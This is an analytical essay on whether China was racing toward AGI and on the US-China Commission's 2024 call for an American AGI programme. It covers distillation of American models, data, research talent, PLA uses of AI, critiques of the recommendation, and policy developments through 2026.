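The Commission worried about American open models, but Chinese developers can also learn from closed ones through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. This requires access to the answers but not to the weights. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages. They then used the examples to further train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

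According to AsiaOne, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models aggressively and on an industrial scale. The House committees say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

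American officials had already complained privately at talks in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published papers are not enough to determine who is right, because a university team's 10,750 examples are little evidence of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. AsiaOne notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Shanghai researchers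 warned that relying on it too much would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If Washington is right, part of China's progress depends on continued access to American models, and blocking fraudulent accounts could slow it. Advances in engineering and model design would be much harder to stop.

### Data, researchers and papers

The Commission expected China to generate 48.6 zettabytes (48.6 trillion gigabytes) of data in 2025 and the United States 30.6. Such totals include vast amounts of video and machine records and do not show how much is useful for training, so the Commission also compared kinds of data. Chinese technology companies see more of what their users do, online and offline, and the surveillance network supplies images for facial recognition. American companies have better-organised business records and more varied users around the world. Most of this comparison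 came from a 2019 article by Matt Sheehan, now at the Carnegie Endowment. He wrote it before ChatGPT made text from the open internet so important, and street-camera footage does little for a model that writes code.

China was also trying to create a market for data. It had set up a National Data Administration in 2023 and had 48 active data exchanges, where companies could trade data under state supervision. The Commission took that number from a *Financial Times* article headlined "China Struggles to Control Data Sales as Companies Shun Official Exchanges", but did not mention that companies were reluctant to use the exchanges.

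By 2026 the Commission saw a larger Chinese advantage in data. In an August report, it argued that American companies had largely used up the open internet, while China was collecting data unavailable on websites, from factories, businesses and the physical world. Kuiken, by then vice chair, said the most important recommendation was for Congress to write a national data strategy (观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of a Reuters story). The data China was collecting should help most with robots and industrial software.

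On people and research, the Commission gave these figures:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where the top 2 percent of AI researchers worked, 2019 | 65% | under 3% |
| Where the top 2 percent worked, 2022 | 57% | 12% |
| Where the top 20 percent worked, 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| Where the top 20 percent worked, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| AI papers | 359,415 | 575,258 |
| Citations of AI papers | 13,296,404 | 8,830,282 |
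| Papers with international co-authors | 132,672 | 114,333 |

The researcher figures come from the think tank MacroPolo, which ranked people by their papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In three years, the American lead among the very top researchers fell from more than 20:1 to less than 5:1. The Commission linked China's growing talent to heavy investment in AI education, including more than 2,000 undergraduate programmes since 2018. But ranking by conference papers misses engineers who build models inside companies and publish little, and the newest figures predate ChatGPT's effect on hiring.

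The Commission rightly gave little weight to China's lead in papers, which shows only how much its researchers publish. It cited plagiarism, fraud and a retraction rate of more than 20 per 10,000 papers, the highest in the world. That rate is only about 0.2 percent, however, so known retractions cannot explain a lead of more than 200,000 papers. Citations are a better measure of influence, though neither count shows who can train the best model. On the Commission's totals, American papers averaged about 37 citations and Chinese papers about 15. But older papers have had longer to collect citations, so these averages understate the current work of a country whose output is growing fast.

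The Commission also cited a "diffusion deficit", the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's term for China's difficulty in spreading new technology from its leading institutions to the rest of the economy. The deficit matters for Helberg's argument about China's total output, but less in a contest to build the most capable model. Cheap open models could help close it. Commission staff argued in *Two Loops* (2026) that such models reduce the computing power a factory needs to use AI, and that the factories then produce more data for China to build on. If so, controls on training chips would not stop China from gaining an advantage in industry.

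### Military use

Witnesses had told the Commission how little outsiders knew about the AI systems the PLA was fielding. For figures, it turned to a 2023 CSET study of almost 2,000 contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020. CSET identified 119 as directly related to AI:

- autonomous vehicles, 38 percent;
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, 17 percent;
- predictive maintenance and logistics, 16 percent;
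- information and electronic warfare, 7 percent;
- simulation and training, 4 percent;
- automatic target recognition, 4 percent;
- command and control, 4 percent;
- other uses, 10 percent.

CSET found that the American military was buying AI for similar purposes. The Commission warned that the sample was dated and covered only unclassified purchases made before ChatGPT's release. The percentages also count contracts rather than money, so a small drone order counts the same as a large intelligence system. The 4 percent is only about five contracts, too few to show that the PLA cares little about AI for command. The study is good evidence that the PLA was buying AI in 2020, but weak evidence of its priorities in 2024.

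The Commission found other reasons for Chinese caution about AI in command. Party leaders may not want to defer to a machine's advice, and the PLA has little data from real wars for training AI. An enemy could also tamper with the training data. The Commission's examples of weapons were mostly early or uncertain. The Blowfish A2, an armed unmanned helicopter, reportedly uses AI to identify ships, vehicles and people. In a May 2024 exercise with Cambodia, Chinese troops showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back. It was a modified product of Unitree, a civilian company that says it does not sell to the PLA.

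The clearest evidence of actual use concerned propaganda. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that Storm-1376, a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party, had used AI-generated content in influence operations across 175 websites and 58 languages. The group spread claims that the American government had started wildfires in Hawaii. Before Taiwan's 2024 election it posted AI-made memes attacking William Lai, the ruling party's candidate and eventual winner, and on election day it posted suspected fake audio of the businessman Terry Gou endorsing another candidate. These figures don't measure how many people believed the posts. Storm-1376 is also not known to be a PLA unit, so the case does not fill the gap in evidence about the PLA that Beauchamp-Mustafaga had described. The Commission's evidence on the PLA consisted of articles and research, including work at Base 311, a psychological-warfare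 unit in Fuzhou, on generating realistic content automatically.

More recently, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems, a technique called distillation (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). The PLA can therefore benefit from the best American models without building their equal, though the papers and patents do not show which of these systems its units use.

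## Did the chapter show that China was racing towards AGI?

The Commission's call for an AGI programme rests on three claims:

- the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage over the others;
- China is trying to build AGI, or soon could;
- a state crash programme is the right American response.

The Commission never set out these claims together, and most of its evidence was about China's general progress in AI, which is relevant to only part of the argument.

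### What the recommendation assumes

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission opened the chapter by writing that a lead in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", would tip the balance of power. That sentence covers AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries, but the Commission did not explain which of them give an advantage to the country that develops them first, or how. For the value of AI, it cited an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. Businesses earn that kind of gain by using AI well, whoever invented it, so the estimate is a better argument for spreading the technology than for racing to build the next version.

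Writers who expect a decisive advantage usually argue that AGI could do AI research, so its owner's small lead would quickly grow. The Commission did not make that argument. A year later, its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) was more specific about quantum computing, warning that being first could have "irreversible strategic consequences" because so many systems rely on encryption that a quantum computer might break. Other experts can test that reasoning, but the Commission gave no testable reasoning for AGI.

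The Commission gave no budget either, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted at the time. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), RAND fellow Matt Chessen and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, estimated that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion of AI-related capital investments in 2025, according to *Two Loops*, the USCC staff paper of March 2026. A new project on that scale would have added less than a third to what those four companies were already investing. Public money might still have bought things that companies neglect, such as protection against spies, but the Commission did not say what the money was for.

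The Commission also did not compare the programme with other options, such as faster permits for power plants and data centres, an agreement with Beijing, or the extra intelligence on Chinese capabilities that Stokes had recommended in February. It did not address how anyone would control the finished system either. Control matters to the argument for racing, because a country would benefit from a system smarter than its best experts only if it could direct that system.

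### Evidence on Chinese intentions

The Commission's history of Chinese technology policy starts with Project 596, the national effort that produced China's first atomic bomb in 1964. It then covers two research programmes, 863 (established in 1986) and 973 (1997). Scientists and entrepreneurs funded by such programmes built a quantum telephone network and the Tianhe-1A, for a time the world's fastest computer. These cases show that Beijing can organise a large technical project and fund it for many years.

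They are weaker evidence of a race to be first. China tested its bomb 19 years after the United States, when other countries had already shown that it could be done. Even the original Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly of only four years, which ended with the Soviet test of 1949.

On AI, the Commission described China reacting to foreign breakthroughs. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo beat the top Chinese player at the board game Go. Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a leader in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. ChatGPT surprised the Chinese industry again in late 2022. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to "fully integrate digital technology into the real economy".

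The Commission showed from this evidence that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but wanting to build AGI is a narrower aim. China could lead by having the most automated factories or the most widely used models, without trying to build a system that beats the best humans at everything. Evidence that China wants to lead in AI supports the claim that it wants AGI only if its leaders believe AGI is the way to lead, and the Commission cited no speech or document in which they said so. The 2017 plan and "AI+" put much of their emphasis on industry and everyday use. The AlphaGo episode may even be a reason for caution about a public American crash programme, since one American success had already helped set off a Chinese national plan.

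The Commission also described China's part in talks on AI safety. China attended Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and agreed with the EU, the United States and 26 other countries to share an approach to identifying and reducing risks. It backed an American-led UN resolution in March 2024, and Chinese and American officials met in Geneva that May. The Commission called this "surface-level engagement" because China would not make firm commitments on military AI. In a 2021 paper to the UN, China had asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI but reserved its use for "legitimate national defense capabilities". China also declined to support an American declaration on responsible military use.

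China's refusal to limit military AI is evidence about weapons rather than AGI, since an army can want better drones and targeting without wanting a machine that surpasses human experts. Its attendance at the talks is just as ambiguous, because a government would attend if it feared AGI or if it hoped to slow its rival down.

### Lovely's critique

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected on the day the report came out, in an article for his newsletter Obsolete titled *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He pointed out that the term AGI appears only where the Commission recommends racing to build it. He was right about the chapter, which names AGI in the recommendation and then discusses chips, computing power, models, data, researchers and safety talks without using the term again.

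Lovely was also right that this leaves no support for Helberg's claim to Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He asked why the Commission had not published solid evidence if it had any, but he did not claim that China was not racing. He undercounted the sources, giving the whole report 344 endnotes when this chapter alone has more than 600. The higher count makes the lack of evidence for this claim more striking, because the Commission documented so much else.

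Several of the technical errors he listed are in the text. The Commission called OpenAI's 2022 chatbot "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". It also wrote, incorrectly, that generative models "can transmit algorithms into text". He missed a footnote that wrongly defines a terawatt-hour, a unit of energy, as an amount of power. None of these errors changes the Commission's findings on chips, most of which came from outside specialists. But they suggest that nobody with a technical background checked the final text closely. Someone with that background might also have questioned the two-part definition of AGI.

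Lovely's argument from the 2017 plan is less conclusive. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for China's AI industry in 2030, which he put at about $190 billion in current dollars. A commercial forecast for the same year was $224 billion for the American market and $155 billion for the Chinese market. He concluded that Beijing had ordinary industrial growth in mind, since AGI should be worth far more. That is a fair reading of what planners expected in 2017, but it is weak evidence of Beijing's aims in 2024, because language models had since changed what many people thought possible and a sales target does not show which research a government funds.

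He compared the AGI claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison fits Helberg's statement, an alarming claim that Reuters passed on without evidence. It fits the chapter less well, because the Commission said that the United States was ahead in chips, computing power and models. Satellite pictures also would not settle the argument about AGI as they settled the one about missiles, because China's intentions are harder to establish than the size of an arsenal.

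Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, added a comment summarizing the physicist Steve Hsu's account of meetings with investors, officials and researchers in China. According to this summary, Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race. He reported that Chinese science rewarded safe, incremental work, and that nobody would spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear approval from the top. His contacts had a "quiet confidence" that China could copy any important breakthrough within a few years and make more money from it. Gwern's account is second-hand and rests on one visitor's conversations. But Hsu had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, so he had no obvious reason to play down its ambition.

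Hsu's account also gives the Commission some support. A country that can copy AGI soon after someone else builds it does not need to race, but it could still become a serious rival. Gwern therefore asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. It could sabotage Chinese projects, threaten war, sell China the technology or enjoy the growth until China caught up. He saw little point in winning the race if the United States would do nothing to preserve its lead.

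### The case for being first anyway

Helberg's public defence was brief. When he spoke to Reuters, he was advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. In the version ThePrint published, he followed his warning about China with the advice to "take them extremely seriously", and suggested faster permits for data centres. Digital Watch made the claim even stronger by reporting that he had highlighted China's "rapid advancements in AGI", which describes results rather than aims.

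Kuiken gave Axios a fuller argument in February 2025. He said that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. This argument did not depend on China racing towards AGI. When he proposed the project to his fellow commissioners, he told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time. He did not want to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought.

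DeepSeek's R1 had appeared a few weeks before the interview, so his warning about surprise looked well judged. But it is a rule for acting without evidence. If the absence of signs of a Chinese programme counts for nothing, no intelligence report could ever show that the race was unnecessary. The government could also prepare for surprise without a crash programme, by speeding up power projects, protecting American labs from theft and watching Chinese ones more closely. These steps would be useful whether or not China was racing.

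Asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese. This didn't address whether any government could control it. He accepted the risks existed and said "we're gonna have to confront those issues". Schriver, then vice chair, was more worried that the United States would be "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead".

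The argument for being first can survive without proof of a Chinese race, but it becomes much weaker. A crash programme can at most eliminate the risk that China builds AGI first, and rushing might raise the risk of losing control of the system. If the two outcomes would be equally bad, the programme helps only if it lowers the first risk by more than it raises the second. If China has a 40 percent chance of being first when Washington does nothing new, the programme could be worthwhile even if it made losing control several points more likely. If that chance is 5 percent because China is not really trying, a five-point rise in the risk of losing control would cancel the whole benefit, even before counting the programme's financial cost. These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks losing control is almost impossible will put the added risk near zero. Evidence about China still matters,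 because China's chance of being first limits how much good the programme could do. An American programme might also increase that chance by persuading Beijing to start its own.

Chessen and Martell agreed that the United States should lead in AGI but thought the Manhattan Project was the wrong model. They expected AGI to be a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon" that wins by existing, and thought the country that applied it best across its economy would gain most. They also feared that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, as the association with bombs had made people distrust nuclear power. A contest of giant building projects might also suit China better, since it was adding power generation five times as fast as the United States.

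They proposed a public, civilian programme like Apollo that would fund education, safety research, data, energy and new approaches to AI as well as AGI itself. They also wanted careful diplomacy to avoid a militarised race. Their proposal covers several things the Commission left out, especially safety. But Apollo was itself a race against a rival superpower, so a friendlier name might not reassure Beijing. Apollo also had a goal everyone could recognise, putting a man on the moon, while neither they nor the Commission gave a usable test for when AGI had been achieved.

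### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence for the Commission's view comes from Chinese companies. In July 2024, four months before the Commission reported, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's goal was AGI. His statement would have been more relevant than anything the commissioners cited about the 1960s. In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that AGI was his company's main objective. Private companies lead the American effort too, so these aims deserve some weight even without a state programme behind them.

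Chinese spending was much lower than such ambitions would suggest. Ngor Luong, who testified in February 2024 and later joined the Commission's staff, wrote the USCC paper *Two Loops*. It cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in 2025, about a ninth of the total for the four American companies. A Bank of America estimate for China was much higher, at $98 billion. Luong also compared the computing power used to train the largest models. xAI's Grok 4 used about 33 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Export controls explain part of this, since they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. Low spending does not prove a lack of interest, but it is hard to reconcile with a national crash programme for AGI.

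Specialists on Chinese policy mostly describe a different goal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but pursuing a "full-stack approach", from chips to applications (Chan, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of the limits they face and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

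Luong, writing for the Commission itself, reached a similar view. In August 2025 China's State Council made widespread adoption the central principle of its AI policy, with targets for science, industry and public services. Luong wrote that China's theory of AI leadership depended on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than on a single breakthrough model. She left open whether China had taken this course by choice or because it was short of chips. If the shortage was the reason, China's aims could change as it gets more chips.

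Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term 通用人工智能 often appears in English as "artificial general intelligence". Citing a 2022 CSET study, Luong explained that in Chinese documents the term means broadly capable AI, without implying that the system equals a human mind. An English reader can therefore misread a plan to develop adaptable factory software as a plan to build AGI. However, a company that keeps making its models more general could reach AGI without ever naming it as a goal.

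The Commission has had trouble learning more first-hand. Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, the Commission's first visit in seven years, and complained that it could not get many of the meetings it wanted, 观察者网 reported. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, said that Beijing saw the Commission as a participant in American policy rather than a neutral fact-finder, and that letting technology executives speak frankly to it would carry risks for China and bring little benefit.

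People in Washington still rely heavily on the 2030 goal when they argue about China. Lin (2026) wrote in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that it comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI. At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026).

The two governments have also begun to talk about shared risks. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them.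 In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Commission did not consider such an agreement as an alternative to racing, but nobody has yet shown that either country could check the other's compliance.

### What became of the proposal

The Commission's public recommendations in 2025 on chips, quantum computing, biotechnology and manufacturing did not repeat the call for an AGI programme. One recommendation on advanced technology competition is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes the idea. The new national goal was "Quantum First" by 2030, which Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) called a "sweeping initiative". The Commission was more open about its evidence this time. It wrote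 that it "presumes" China is racing to build a quantum computer that can break encryption and is probably hiding its most advanced work, which showed readers that this was an assumption. It had attached no such warning to the AGI proposal in 2024.

Another 2025 recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission would let Chinese customers rent some advanced American chips through the cloud. The chips would stay under American control, and providers would have to check who was using them and report suspicious activity. Officials would set the limits on computing power. Supervising Chinese AI development in this way is a different approach from trying to build AGI first.

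By 2026 the Commission was concentrating on data and on China's hold over the layers of AI technology. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair, has a chapter on each. Radio Free Asia's Mandarin service summarised the main proposals among the report's 30 recommendations and mentioned no AGI programme. On AI, the Commission wanted independent security checks on Chinese open models in sensitive uses, and wanted exporters to prove that selling advanced chips to China would not leave American buyers short.

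Congress had not created the AGI programme by December 2026. The nearest thing to it was the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department project that President Trump launched in November 2025. In his order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the project's stated purpose was to speed up scientific research with AI, not to race to AGI.

Lawmakers were by then more worried about the spread of cheap Chinese models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee compared these models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American telephone companies kept buying that equipment after a 2012 security warning because it was affordable and worked, and removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committees concluded that China was deliberately using open models to make other countries dependent on it, and wanted an American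 alternative. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).
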